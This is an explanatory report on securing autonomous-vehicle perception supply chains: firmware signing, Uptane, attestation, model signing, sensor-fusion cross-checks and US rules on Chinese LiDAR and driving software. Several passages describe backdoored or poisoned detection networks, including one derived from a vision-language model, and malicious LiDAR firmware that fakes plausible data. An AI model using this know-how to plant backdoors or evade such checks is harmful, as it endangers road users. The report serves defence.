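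Researchers have used mathematical tools to search Uptane for flaws. Hagen and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis by Lorch and others that found all five previously known vulnerabilities and six new ones, which the standard's maintainers acknowledged. Another team showed that some attacks work if a carmaker leaves out a defence such as the expiry check. Hagen and colleagues, who work at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars, modelled an alternative called UniSUF and proved that its design meets most of their security requirements. For one requirement, that every update eventually finishes, they gave an argument instead of a machine-checked proof.

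Uptane explicitly does not address malware inside a trusted package or attacks on the system that builds the software. It would therefore securely deliver firmware that was malicious before signing, which is the second gap Hallyburton and Pajic describe.

### Authenticating the sensor's data

An attacker with access to the car's wiring could alter the LiDAR's data on its way to the computer without touching the LiDAR itself. Authenticated links prevent this. The sensor uses a secret key to add a short code to each message, and the computer checks the code with its own copy of the key. A match shows that the message came from a device with the key and that nobody changed it.

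MACsec protects data sent over Ethernet, which many LiDARs use. *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (2026) explains that in the industry's MACsec profile for cars, the factory assigns a long-lived key to each link, and the devices at the two ends derive short-lived keys from it. MACsec protects each link separately, so if the data passes through a network switch, a compromised switch could alter it before sending it on.

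For cameras, the MIPI Alliance, an industry group, has written specifications for authenticating components and protecting images, which it lists in *MIPI Security*. A further specification, released in December 2025 according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*, protects the commands that a computer sends to a camera. Without such protection, an attacker might be able to change a camera's exposure so that it records a white image.

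LiDAR produces points so quickly that the choice of cryptography matters. *Certified Control* (2021) timed several ways of signing and checking 100 LiDAR points. A hash with a shared secret took 1.4 milliseconds, a fast public-key method called Ed25519 took 18.1, and RSA took 506. Even the hash would be too slow to use on every point. Signing 100 points with it took 0.6 milliseconds, so signing a million points per second would take 6 seconds of computing for every second of driving. Authenticating whole packets, each containing many points, as MACsec does, takes much less computing.

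None of this stops an implant like Duke's, which alters the points inside the sensor.

### Attestation while driving

Attestation lets a device prove cryptographically, while it is in use, which code it is running. Usually, the driving computer sends the LiDAR a new random number. Protected hardware in the LiDAR hashes the firmware and signs the hash together with the number. The computer then verifies the signature and checks the hash against a list of approved versions. The random number prevents the LiDAR from reusing an old answer.

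The protected hardware is essential because malicious firmware that measured itself could report the approved hash. Uptane's version reports have this weakness. Each unit signs a report of its installed software for the carmaker, but Uptane acknowledges that an attacker who controls the unit's key can sign false reports.

Repeatedly hashing all of a control unit's firmware could slow the unit down. Dafoe, Chen and Chen (2026), in *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs*, tested a faster method called DACER, in which each control unit checks random samples of its own firmware. On their prototype, producing a proof for a 200-kibibyte sample took about 40 milliseconds, and verifying it took 32.

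Sampling takes longer to find a small change in a large file. If the firmware is 400 kibibytes and an attacker has altered one small block, each 200-kibibyte sample has a 50% chance of including that block, so five checks would have a 97% chance of finding it. If a LiDAR had 40,000 kibibytes of firmware, a sample of that size would cover only 0.5%, and reaching 95% would take about 600 checks, or ten minutes at one check a second.

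Compromised firmware might also block the alarm, so in DACER neighbouring units raise it. A unit's protected hardware releases a secret value only if its checks have passed, and the neighbours raise the alarm if the value doesn't arrive. The unit's storage then restores the last good firmware, which took 1.3 seconds in the prototype. The unit also has to restart, and the main controller chooses when, because restarting a brake controller at the wrong moment could cause a crash.

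Dafoe and colleagues tested DACER on development boards, not on a LiDAR or in a moving car. They assume that the protected hardware is secure and consider only malware saved in permanent storage, so DACER could miss code that exists only in working memory.

Hallyburton and Pajic recommend attestation for LiDARs but write that it is not yet standard for sensors. They warn that it could add delay and new points of failure. For example, if a car stops whenever a LiDAR does not respond, a faulty attestation chip could strand the car. An integrator might instead have the car slow down and repeat the check before treating the LiDAR as failed.

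### Signing a neural network

An integrator can check a network's weights the same way as firmware, by comparing their hash with one the supplier has signed. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues) announced a free tool for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which works with models of any format and size. The contributors came from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer.

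The publisher can sign with an ordinary private key or through Sigstore, a service that links the signature to an online account. In the method described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user has to state which account should have signed the model, because anyone can sign a model and a valid signature from an unknown account proves very little.

Version 1.1.1 of the tool, from October 2025, was still labelled "alpha", according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). HiddenLayer says that Nvidia's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, two large sources of models, are adopting the format. A carmaker can protect a neural network in the car without this tool by sending the weights in a signed Uptane update, because an Uptane image can contain data as well as code.

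Compressing and compiling a network for the car changes its hash, so the supplier's signature no longer matches. The integrator therefore has to sign the compiled file and record which original it came from. Otherwise, someone could swap the network after the supplier signs it.

If an outsider poisoned a model's training data, its creators will unknowingly sign a network with a backdoor. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) therefore goes slightly too far in describing a signature as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended.

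### Recording data and parent models

A signature on the weights doesn't prove how the supplier trained them. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, therefore proposes tamper-proof records about models as well as signatures. Meiklejohn and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that publishers could also use Sigstore to prove facts about their training datasets.

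If a supplier signs a hash of each dataset, an integrator can confirm that it has the same files the supplier listed and screen them for poisoned examples. But the signed list doesn't prove that the supplier trained on those files and nothing else. To check this, someone would have to repeat the training or run it on hardware that produces its own proof. An accurate list could also include poisoned data. For example, MIRAGE's 16 poisoned scenes would have been listed as part of an ordinary dataset.

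A bill of materials can hold these details for an AI system. Two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for models and datasets. For Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, the list could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | Alpamayo 1.5, with a hash of its weights |
| Parent model | Cosmos-Reason2 |
| Parent of that model | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct |
| Training data | 80,000 hours of driving video, three million reasoning examples, 17 public datasets |
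| Changes since download | The integrator's own training, compression and compilation |

If someone found a backdoor in the Qwen model, an integrator with such lists could quickly find every car whose network is derived from that model. Without the lists, engineers would have to trace each network's origins through published descriptions, which can be incomplete, as they are for Alpamayo 2 Super.

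### Calibration tables

The third gap Hallyburton and Pajic identify is that a firmware signature often doesn't cover calibration tables and settings. This is because every LiDAR of a model can run the same signed firmware, but each one has slightly different lasers and needs its own table.

The LiDAR maker can close much of this gap by signing each table together with the sensor's serial number. The sensor then rejects a table that someone has altered or copied from another unit. Attestation can also include the table's hash. The workshop's tool can use the technician's own key to sign each change to the car's file of sensor positions and angles.

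Uptane can deliver calibration data as a signed image, but it does not cover problems with programming through the car's diagnostic port, which a workshop would often use to change that data. A signature from an authorised technician also doesn't prove that the calibration angles are right.

### Which control stops which component?

The table applies when every control works as designed and nobody has stolen a key. "If covered" means the control works only if the integrator or supplier has extended it to calibration tables.

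| Control | Firmware altered in transit | Firmware malicious before signing | Poisoned model, valid signature | Altered calibration table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check at installation | Stops it | No effect | No effect | Stops it if covered |
| Secure boot in the LiDAR | Stops it at the next start | No effect | No effect | Stops it if covered |
| Uptane | Stops it | No effect | No effect | Stops it if covered |
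| Authenticated sensor link | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Attestation | Detects it | No effect | No effect | Detects it if covered |
| Signed records of training data | Not relevant | Not relevant | May help trace the source | Not relevant |
| Bill of materials | No effect | Helps find affected cars later | Helps find affected cars later | No effect |

None of the measures in the table stops the malicious firmware or the poisoned model before someone discovers them, because the supplier approved both. Catching them earlier requires examining the code or the model itself.

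Attestation makes an independent laboratory's review of firmware more useful, because the car can check that its LiDAR is running the reviewed code and not different code with the same version number.

### Start-up time and cost

The common objection that secure boot slows start-up applies less to LiDARs than to other parts. Dafoe and colleagues write that control units typically have to start within 50 to 100 milliseconds, and that checking a signature over the entire firmware generally takes too long. Engineers have tried finishing the check in the background or doing it when the car shuts down. An Ouster OS1 LiDAR, however, takes about 60 seconds to start, according to its manual. If its processor could hash 50 megabytes a second, checking 100 megabytes of firmware would add two seconds.

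Cost is a more serious objection for a sensor that sells for less than $200. A $1 security chip, for example, would add 0.5% to the price of a $200 sensor. Hesai sold 729,700 LiDARs in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have paid about $730,000 for the chips that quarter. Many processors already include secure boot, which would reduce the hardware cost further. The larger expense is probably work such as putting a unique key in every sensor at the factory and running a secure signing system.

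According to Uptane, its cost is minimal if a carmaker includes it in a design from the start, but harder to estimate if the carmaker adds it to an existing update system.

### Keys that have to last for decades

Ouster plans to produce its Rev8 sensors for 10 years. If a car built in the last of those years stays on the road for another 15, someone has to protect the signing keys, and be able to replace them, for 25 years. By then, the original staff will have left and the cryptography may be obsolete. A manufacturer can burn spare root keys into each chip, but it has to decide to do so before it makes the first sensor.

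Repairs also complicate key management. A replacement LiDAR has a different key from the old one, even if both are the same model, so the carmaker's server may treat the repair as an attack. Uptane recommends that authorised mechanics report each replacement. A carmaker could instead let the car register new parts automatically for a short time, which is easier for the workshop but makes a real attack more likely to go unnoticed.

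After a serious key theft, Uptane advises carmakers to bring affected cars to a dealer, because a remote repair is hard to verify without trusted hardware. For a large fleet, these visits could cost far more than the security chips.

A carmaker can withdraw signing rights from a supplier that goes out of business and give them to another company. But without the source code, the new company may have no practical way to fix the old firmware.

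### When a supplier won't show its code

Suppliers often refuse to disclose how their sensors work. Ouster's terms of sale, for example, prohibit customers from inspecting the inside of an OS1 lidar or reverse-engineering any part of it. Signing and attestation can still work under such terms, because the integrator needs only a hash of each approved version. Since the hash doesn't reveal the code, it also gives the integrator no evidence of what the code does.

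Uptane allows a carmaker to require signatures from several parties on the same file. The carmaker could require signatures from both the supplier and an independent laboratory that has read the source code in confidence and matched it to the finished firmware. A malicious supplier would then also have to get its code past the laboratory's reviewers. However, each update would have to wait for the laboratory, which could be dangerous when the update fixes an urgent safety fault.

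## Can the rest of the car catch a component that lies?

If a malicious part gets past inspection and signing, an integrator can still try to expose it using the rest of the car. Other sensors can reveal many kinds of false data, but nobody has published detection or false-alarm rates for such checks against an implant like Duke's. Hallyburton and Pajic rank these checks below protecting the sensor itself and leave testing them to future work.

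### Comparing the LiDAR with a camera

The software has the positions of the camera and the LiDAR on the car, so it can calculate where each LiDAR point should appear in the camera image. If the camera network detects a barrel where the LiDAR has found only empty road, one of them is wrong. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) proposes a check of this kind. In its experiments, black fabric that absorbs near-infrared light hid parts of the roadside from LiDAR but stayed visible to cameras. Where cameras work poorly, it proposes relying more on radar and thermal imaging.

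The comparison works only if each sensor has its own list of detections. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) distinguishes early fusion, which combines the sensors' data before a network looks for objects, from late fusion, which detects objects separately for each sensor and then matches the boxes. Early fusion produces only one list, so there is nothing to compare. For example, BadFusion's camera patch corrupted the fused result although the LiDAR data was untouched. An integrator that uses early fusion could run a small extra detector on each sensor, but this would require more computing.

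Some false data would still pass, such as an object that malware has shifted along the line of sight. Radar measures distance directly, so it should be a better check on that attack.

Even full agreement between two sensors is weak evidence that they are right if an attacker can manipulate both. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated such an attack by adding matching false objects to recorded camera and LiDAR data from 400 KITTI scenes, which deceived a fusion network 85.5% of the time. A roadside attacker would have to synchronise two physical attacks, but an insider who can change both sensors' software would not.

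### Shadows, density and motion

The software can also check whether LiDAR data is physically plausible. A solid object blocks the laser and leaves an empty shadow behind it, and a nearby object returns more points than a distant one. *ADoPT* (2023) describes earlier defences that look for objects that break these rules. The Duke implant put shadows behind its phantom people and gave them a realistic density, so it would probably pass both checks.

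Shadows can reveal a missing object too. If an implant deletes only a barrel's points, the road behind the barrel is still blank, leaving a shadow with no object to cast it. Kim and Kaur describe a method that searches for such shadows. They warn that noise and the sensor's limits also leave blank patches, which can cause false alarms. The method would fail if the malware filled the gap with background, as one of the simulated attacks from 2023 did.

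Another check uses an object's past motion, an idea that *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) introduced for point clouds. The software predicts where each object should be in the next scan and compares the prediction with the detection. If the LiDAR makes ten scans a second, someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 14 cm between scans. A pedestrian who suddenly appears on open road, or vanishes without passing behind anything, is therefore suspicious.

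However, real people step out from behind vans, and an implant could make its phantom walk in from the side. *ADoPT* adds that checks based on a detection network's output can lose small objects such as pedestrians and cyclists, so its method works on the raw points.

Researchers designed these methods to counter spoofing from outside the car, and the results may not carry over to an implant. Hallyburton and Pajic argue that malware inside the sensor can make its false points match the scene in density, brightness and continuity.

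### How many sensors does it take?

Suppose the camera detects a barrel and the LiDAR does not. Either the LiDAR has missed a real barrel or the camera has detected one that isn't there, and neither comparing the two readings nor ordinary fusion reveals which sensor is wrong. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that fusion can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it.

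A radar could break a tie between two other sensors. A majority vote needs 2f + 1 sensors in total to outvote f compromised ones, so it needs three sensors if one is compromised and five if two are. This holds only if all the working sensors can detect the object and the sensors don't share a cause of failure.

A camera may miss a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, and a plastic barrel may return only a weak radar echo. If one of three sensors can't detect an object, the car is left with two that disagree.

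Three LiDARs with the same firmware can't reliably check one another, because one implant can alter them all. S&P Global has published the view that Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, need different kinds of sensor and several LiDARs. Against a malicious supplier, the different kinds of sensor help much more than the extra LiDARs. Similarly, if one company annotates the training data for both the camera and LiDAR networks, a malicious annotator could teach both to miss the same object.

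Even a proper vote gives less protection than it seems to. If each sensor independently misses 5% of pedestrians, a majority vote of three working sensors misses about 0.7%. If an implant makes one sensor miss every pedestrian, the vote fails whenever either of the others misses, which is 9.75% of the time and worse than using one working sensor alone. Braking whenever any sensor detects a pedestrian would cut the misses to 0.25% even with the implant, but a single compromised sensor could then stop the car by reporting a pedestrian who isn't there.

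### Do cameras cover for a failed LiDAR?

The Duke vehicle hit a barrel when its LiDAR sent false data, even though its cameras were working. Quartz reported that David Li, Hesai's chief executive, argues that the failure of one sensor would not leave a self-driving vehicle blind, because it also has cameras and radar. The crash does not contradict his argument, which fits a sensor that stops sending data rather than one that sends false data.

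As an example with invented numbers, suppose the software takes a weighted average of each sensor's confidence that there is a barrel ahead, and brakes if the result is at least 0.5. The camera's confidence is 0.9. If the LiDAR sends nothing, the software notices and uses the camera alone.

| What the LiDAR sends | LiDAR has 70% of the weight | LiDAR has 40% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct data (confidence 0.9) | 0.90, car brakes | 0.90, car brakes |
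| Nothing | 0.90, car brakes | 0.90, car brakes |
| False clear road (confidence 0) | 0.27, car hits the barrel | 0.54, car brakes |

Real fusion software is more complicated, but the Duke vehicle behaved much like the design that gives the LiDAR 70% of the weight. It also made an emergency stop when the LiDAR stopped sending data, which was safe, but the cameras did not take over and complete the journey.

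Li's reassurance therefore depends on how much weight a system gives to LiDAR, which the integrator decides, not Hesai. In Hesai's announcement that it was joining Nvidia's inspection lab, Li also called LiDAR "often the primary sensor responsible for detecting hazards". Cars that use LiDAR this way are the most exposed to false LiDAR data.

Giving the LiDAR less weight makes the car more vulnerable to a backdoor in the camera network. In the 40% design, a backdoored camera network that missed the barrel would lower the score to 0.36, and the car would hit the barrel even if the LiDAR worked perfectly.

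There is little evidence on how much sensor fusion protects production cars. Zhang and colleagues found that many LiDAR attacks affect the vehicle only if LiDAR dominates the fusion. But of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, researchers had tested only 4 against a system with fusion.

### Estimating trust with MATE

Software can also adjust the weights as it learns which sources are reliable. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) do this in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* for a group of vehicles and roadside sensors, which they call agents. Each agent sends its detected objects to a central computer, which the method assumes is trustworthy.

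MATE, the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator, first works out what each agent should be able to detect. An agent's view in any direction ends at the furthest LiDAR echo, so MATE doesn't penalise the agent for missing a pedestrian behind a van. It then compares the agent's objects with the combined list. An agent gains trust when it detects objects that trusted agents also detect, and loses trust when it misses them or reports others.

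MATE stores its trust in each agent as two numbers, α and β, which act as running counts of good and bad observations:

average trust = α ÷ (α + β)

An observation has a value v, from 0 for a contradiction to 1 for agreement, and a confidence c. It changes the counts as follows:

α increases by c × v

β increases by w × c × (1 − v)

The weight w is normally 1 but larger for clearly bad observations, so an agent loses trust faster than it gains it. For example, suppose an agent starts with α = 8 and β = 2, an average trust of 0.8. With c = 0.9 and w = 3, three bad observations of v = 0.1 reduce this to 0.47. The agent would then need 65 good observations of v = 0.9 to get back to 0.8. (MATE also lets old evidence fade, which this example ignores.)

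The researchers tested MATE at simulated road junctions with four agents each. When one agent reported stationary false objects, MATE removed 94% of the tracking error that the attack had added. When two of the four reported moving false objects, the average reduction was 76%. In a third test, one agent stopped reporting two real objects. The other agents made up for the omission, so the combined picture barely changed, but MATE still quickly marked the attacked agent as untrustworthy.

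Hallyburton and Pajic also report nearly 90% accuracy in identifying compromised agents. This figure measures how close the trust estimates were, on average, to the correct end of the scale, so it is not a detection rate. In the first test, the scores were 87% for agents and 92% for objects. Neither score measures how often MATE would wrongly flag a working sensor as compromised.

MATE can fail if several attackers coordinate their false objects, or if too few agents can observe the same place. All the agents in the simulation used versions of one detection network, PointPillars, so a backdoor in that network could have deceived several of them at once. The researchers did not test MATE on the sensors of a single car, where an implant could also falsify the estimate of what the LiDAR can detect. They left that problem for future work.

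Comparing data with nearby cars helps only if those cars don't have the same implant. One light signal could activate every compromised sensor that receives it, and several robotaxis from one fleet might then all report a blocked road as clear. A roadside sensor from a different supplier would be a much better check.

### When the car cannot decide

If the sensors still disagree, deleting the disputed object is dangerous. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) warns that a simple consistency check could discard a real obstacle because the camera missed it in poor light. MATE instead flags a distrusted object and keeps tracking it.

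When its sensors disagree, a car can usually start by slowing down. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 4 metres from 25 km/h. Slowing down also gives the sensors more time and new viewing angles. If they still disagree, the car could ask a remote operator for help or pull over. Stopping in the lane is a last resort, because another vehicle may hit the car.

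Even a low false-alarm rate can cause many needless stops. Suppose a check runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. Each car would have one about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 15 hours a day, would have 540 a day. The software could require a disagreement to last half a second before reacting, which should remove many of these, but a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time.

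Integrators need to measure the false-alarm rate on their own cars, and public data is of limited help. According to Possenti and colleagues, datasets of difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather and include few firmware or calibration faults. Their free toolkit can add 94 kinds of simulated fault to camera, LiDAR and radar recordings and labels each affected frame. But it does not simulate an attacker who is trying to make the data look normal.

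### Cutting sensors off

An integrator can also limit what an undetected bad part can do. The simplest step is to keep the LiDAR off the internet and let it exchange only the expected kinds of data with the driving computer. The Next Web reported Li's claim that Hesai's sensors cannot send data back to the company, but an integrator that isolates the sensor doesn't have to rely on that claim. Isolation also prevents the supplier from sending an update or a shutdown command directly, but it does not stop a backdoor triggered by a date or a light signal.

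A one-way data link uses hardware that lets measurements out of the sensor and nothing in. This would stop a hacked driving computer from tampering with the LiDAR. However, the LiDAR has to receive a clock signal, settings and updates, and attestation requires the computer to send it a random number. The integrator would have to add a separate clock line and a service connector, and give up attestation while driving. A two-way link with strict filtering is probably the better compromise for most cars.

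### Buying from more than one supplier

An integrator could fit LiDARs from different makers to the same car, which would give independent readings wherever their views overlap. It could also use one maker's sensors in half the fleet and another's in the rest. Splitting the fleet this way does not protect any individual car, but it makes it much harder for one backdoor to disable the whole fleet.

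Using more suppliers also raises the chance of picking a bad one. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of shipping a backdoor. With one supplier, there is a 2% chance that the whole fleet has it. With two suppliers that each equip half the fleet, the chance that at least half the fleet is affected rises to about 4%, but the chance that all of it is affected falls to 0.04%. This assumes that the suppliers don't share chips, subcontractors or code.

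There seem to be no public figures on the cost of mixed sourcing. LiDARs differ in their beam patterns, range, timing and brightness scales, so a network trained on one may perform worse on another. Engineers have to calibrate the new sensor, record and annotate new drives, retrain the network, and test every release with each sensor. If this cost $2 million, it would add $2,000 per car to a fleet of 1,000 but only $20 per car to a fleet of 100,000, so mixed sourcing is much easier to justify for a mass-market carmaker than for a small robotaxi company.

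Shared platforms could reduce the work of qualifying a second supplier's sensor. Hesai (2026) describes itself as one of several partners with sensors qualified for Nvidia's Hyperion, so a carmaker that uses the platform would not have to qualify another sensor from scratch. But the choice of LiDAR suppliers is shrinking. TechInsights reports that Luminar and Mobileye have left LiDAR programmes and that many carmakers are moving to imaging radar, which produces a more detailed picture than ordinary radar. An imaging radar from an unrelated supplier might be a better cross-check than a second LiDAR.

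### Staged updates and fleet-wide monitoring

In a staged update, the integrator sends new firmware to perhaps 1% of its cars, waits a week or two, and then extends it to the rest. Each car keeps the previous version so that it can roll back if the new one fails. This limits the damage from ordinary bugs and crude sabotage. But a backdoor could stay dormant during the trial, and a fault like Hesai's leap-year bug would go unnoticed unless the trial included the date that triggers it.

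Rolling back firmware conflicts with the rule that cars should reject old versions, but the integrator can temporarily allow a return to one named version.

A central server can detect patterns across the fleet that no single car could. Suppose a fleet's LiDARs fail independently, at a combined rate of about one per hour. Five failures would fall within the same minute by chance about once in 180,000 years. Such a cluster would almost certainly have a common cause, but that could be a bug, a hailstorm or an attack. Operators would also benefit from sharing these alerts, because the leap-year failure disrupted several US fleets, according to the OECD summary.

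A LiDAR that sends false data reports no failure, so the cars should also upload cases in which their sensors disagree. If disagreements are common in cars with one version of the LiDAR firmware and rare in otherwise identical cars, the firmware is the likely cause. Using several suppliers and staging updates makes this comparison possible, because different cars then have different parts or versions at the same time. If the disagreements cluster on one street, someone may be attacking from the roadside. But an attacker who used an implant only once, against one car, would leave no pattern.

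## What do laws and standards require?

The United States bans Chinese driving software in new cars from model year 2027, but the ban doesn't cover LiDARs or their firmware. A stricter bill is close to a vote in the House of Representatives, but it also appears to leave Chinese LiDAR legal. European and Chinese regulators mostly instead require carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks wherever a part comes from, which helps against hackers and careless suppliers but does little about a supplier that lies.

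### What the American rule bans

The US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains the reasons for its connected-vehicle rule in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). BIS argues that China and Russia can force companies under their jurisdiction to cooperate with their intelligence services, which could then steal data from American cars or control the cars remotely.

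BIS first considered six vehicle systems, including driver assistance and battery management. Commenters urged it to concentrate on the most serious risks, and it kept only vehicle connectivity systems and automated driving systems. A connectivity system communicates with the outside world by radio, for example through a mobile network or Wi-Fi. An automated driving system can do all the driving for a sustained period, so ordinary driver assistance doesn't count. BIS decided to regulate the hardware and software of connectivity systems, but only the software of automated driving systems.

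The text in force is in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), the online code of federal regulations, as part 791, subpart D of title 15. It contains three bans, all aimed at companies that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over:

- From model year 2027, carmakers may not import or sell cars with connectivity or automated-driving software from such a company.
- From model year 2030, importers may not bring in connectivity hardware from such a company. For parts with no model year, the ban starts on 1 January 2029.
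- From model year 2027, a carmaker that is itself under Chinese or Russian control may not sell cars with this hardware or software, whoever made it. It also may not run commercial services with self-driving cars.

Several exclusions matter for perception systems:

- **Firmware**, meaning software written for a particular device mainly to control, configure and communicate with it.
- **Open-source software**, if anyone can use, change and share its complete human-readable source code. A company that modifies the software for its own product and keeps the changes private loses this exclusion.
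- **Older software components**, if they date from before 17 March 2026 and no company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction has maintained or altered them since.
- **Heavy vehicles**, with a maximum loaded weight of more than 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg).

### Four products under the rule

A carmaker can legally buy a Chinese LiDAR with closed Chinese firmware. The definition of a connectivity system excludes parts that only handle sensing, and gives LiDAR as an example. The firmware exclusion covers the code inside the LiDAR, which is where an implant like Duke's would be. The driver that unpacks the sensor's packets on the main computer may also count as firmware, because its main purpose is to communicate with the device.

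The legal position is less clear if the sensor also runs a detection network. BIS could treat that network as driving software, because recognising pedestrians isn't obviously part of controlling a LiDAR. A LiDAR with its own Wi-Fi connection might also lose the sensing exclusion, because it would do more than sensing.

The rule is much stricter about a closed Chinese detection model. The rule doesn't mention neural networks, but a network that finds obstacles for a self-driving car directly enables automated driving, so the ban probably applies from model year 2027. Carmakers could still use the same model for driver assistance. They could also keep a version that the Chinese developer finished before 17 March 2026 and hasn't changed since. That exclusion prevents the developer from adding a backdoor in a later update, but it doesn't protect against one that was already there.

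The hardest case is a Chinese model whose developer publishes the weights and the code that runs them but keeps the training code and data private. If "source code" means only the code that runs the model, the open-source exclusion may apply. But weights are not human-readable in any useful sense, and nobody can rebuild them without the training code and data, so BIS could equally decide that the complete source is not available. A carmaker that fine-tuned the model and kept its version private would probably lose the exclusion either way.

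A model's release date can matter more than its licence. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL, the model behind Alpamayo 1.5, in 2025, so a carmaker could probably rely on the exclusion for older software. Nvidia's changes to the model probably wouldn't alter this, because Nvidia is American. The exclusion wouldn't cover a Chinese model released in the summer of 2026. If the carmaker used such a model only to train a smaller one of its own, the car might contain no Chinese software, but the rule doesn't address the risk that a backdoor can sometimes survive this process, known as distillation.

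The rule does not cover self-driving trucks above the weight limit. A fully loaded articulated truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, eight times the limit, so its maker may use closed Chinese driving software as well as a Chinese LiDAR. The exclusion also covers city buses like the Yutong that Ruter tested in Norway. When BIS issued the rule, it said it planned separate rules for heavy vehicles, but the exclusion was still in the regulations in July 2026.

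### What a carmaker has to declare

At least 60 days before it first imports or sells a new model year, a carmaker must send BIS a Declaration of Conformity. In it, a company officer certifies that the regulated software does not come from a banned source and that the company has checked its supply chain. The company must also keep records that identify the author and supplier of every proprietary addition to the software. BIS proposed requiring carmakers to submit a bill of materials, but under the final rule this is only one way to keep the records.

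The declaration is about where software comes from, so a carmaker could truthfully sign one for American software with a backdoor in it. A software update doesn't require a new declaration unless the carmaker finds that the old one was misleading about the software's source.

The rule also does nothing about insiders, so companies must rely on their own controls to manage the risk from employees of any nationality. Software doesn't count as Chinese merely because Chinese citizens worked on it, which sensibly protects engineers at American and European companies.

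BIS can permit transactions that the rule would otherwise ban, and it does not publish its decisions on individual applications. In 2026 it added an Approved Supplier Registry, according to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable. Suppliers can apply by showing that they have adequately reduced the national security risks, and carmakers may then buy the products that BIS approves. BIS also narrowed a temporary exemption for vehicles on public roads, so it now covers only testing.

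### Does the new bill cover LiDAR?

The Connected Vehicle Security Act would turn much of the rule into law and tighten it. Senators Bernie Moreno, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2026. In July the Senate commerce committee sent an amended version to the full Senate, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee Advances Connected Vehicle Security Act* (2026).

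On 2 December, sponsors from both chambers announced an agreement on the text. Stumpf explains in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that the House could vote in the week of 7 December under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate and the president would still have to approve it.

The agreed text of the connected-vehicle security bill appears not to cover LiDAR. EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) describes the latest House version. From 2027 it would ban vehicles and driving software linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and from 2030 it would ban connectivity hardware. The listed hardware includes modems, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules, satellite-communication systems and some battery electronics, but not LiDAR. The restrictions would expire after 15 years unless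 the commerce secretary certified they were still necessary.

The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), defines connectivity hardware by its role in radio communication, which leaves out LiDAR because it uses light to measure distances. The bill's definitions omit the current rule's exclusions for sensing, firmware and open-source software, but a clause near the end keeps all existing exclusions in force and requires the commerce secretary to review them from 2030. If the agreed text retains that clause, Chinese LiDAR and its firmware would stay legal until that review at the earliest.

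The original bill would settle one of the rule's uncertainties by explicitly covering any machine-learning model that directly enables an automated driving system's decisions or control. The law firm Akin Gump writes in *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime* (2026) that this wording removes any ambiguity about whether such models are in scope. The bill wouldn't settle whether a model with public weights is open source, since the open-source exclusion would also remain in place until the review.

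The bill may not cover heavy trucks for several more years. Its definition of a connected vehicle has no weight limit, but the clause that keeps old exclusions could preserve the current limit for that time. Truck drivers may not expect the delay. An association of independent drivers has urged the Senate to pass the bill, citing the danger of 80,000-pound driverless vehicles, according to The Trucker.

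Two other bills target Chinese LiDAR. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's SAFE LiDAR bill, from December 2025, would phase it out of American vehicles and critical infrastructure, and Senators Ted Budd and Tammy Baldwin have a separate bill against it. A broader transport bill, which a House committee approved 48 to 1 in May 2026, covers whole vehicles. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it would bar manufacturers under a foreign adversary's control from the American market, but exempt some whose transactions comply with the BIS rule.

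### What the Pentagon's listing of Hesai forbids

The Pentagon added Hesai to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2024. The list restricts only the Pentagon's purchases, so Zoox and other American customers can continue to use Hesai's sensors. A listed company can still lose business, because customers and investors may worry that stricter measures will follow.

The Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies since 30 June 2026. From 30 June 2027, it must also stop buying products that contain their goods, although Congress exempted components. A separate provision in the defence act for 2025 stops the Pentagon from buying or operating Chinese LiDAR. Without that provision, the exemption could have allowed a Hesai LiDAR in a military truck.

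Hesai sued over its listing in 2024 and denies any link to the Chinese military. A federal judge in Washington upheld the listing in July 2025, and Hesai appealed. The case concerns the company's ties to China's defence industry, so its final outcome would not show whether Hesai's sensors contain malicious code.

### Rules that apply to every supplier

In the European Union, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker must meet UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, and UN Regulation 156, on software updates, to get a new model approved. The United States doesn't apply these regulations, and its road-safety regulator offers voluntary guidance instead.

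Under Regulation 155, a carmaker needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity risks and must renew the certificate every three years. It must also collect and verify information from its supply chain to show that it has identified the risks from suppliers. Regulation 156 requires the carmaker to protect updates from tampering and track which software each vehicle runs.

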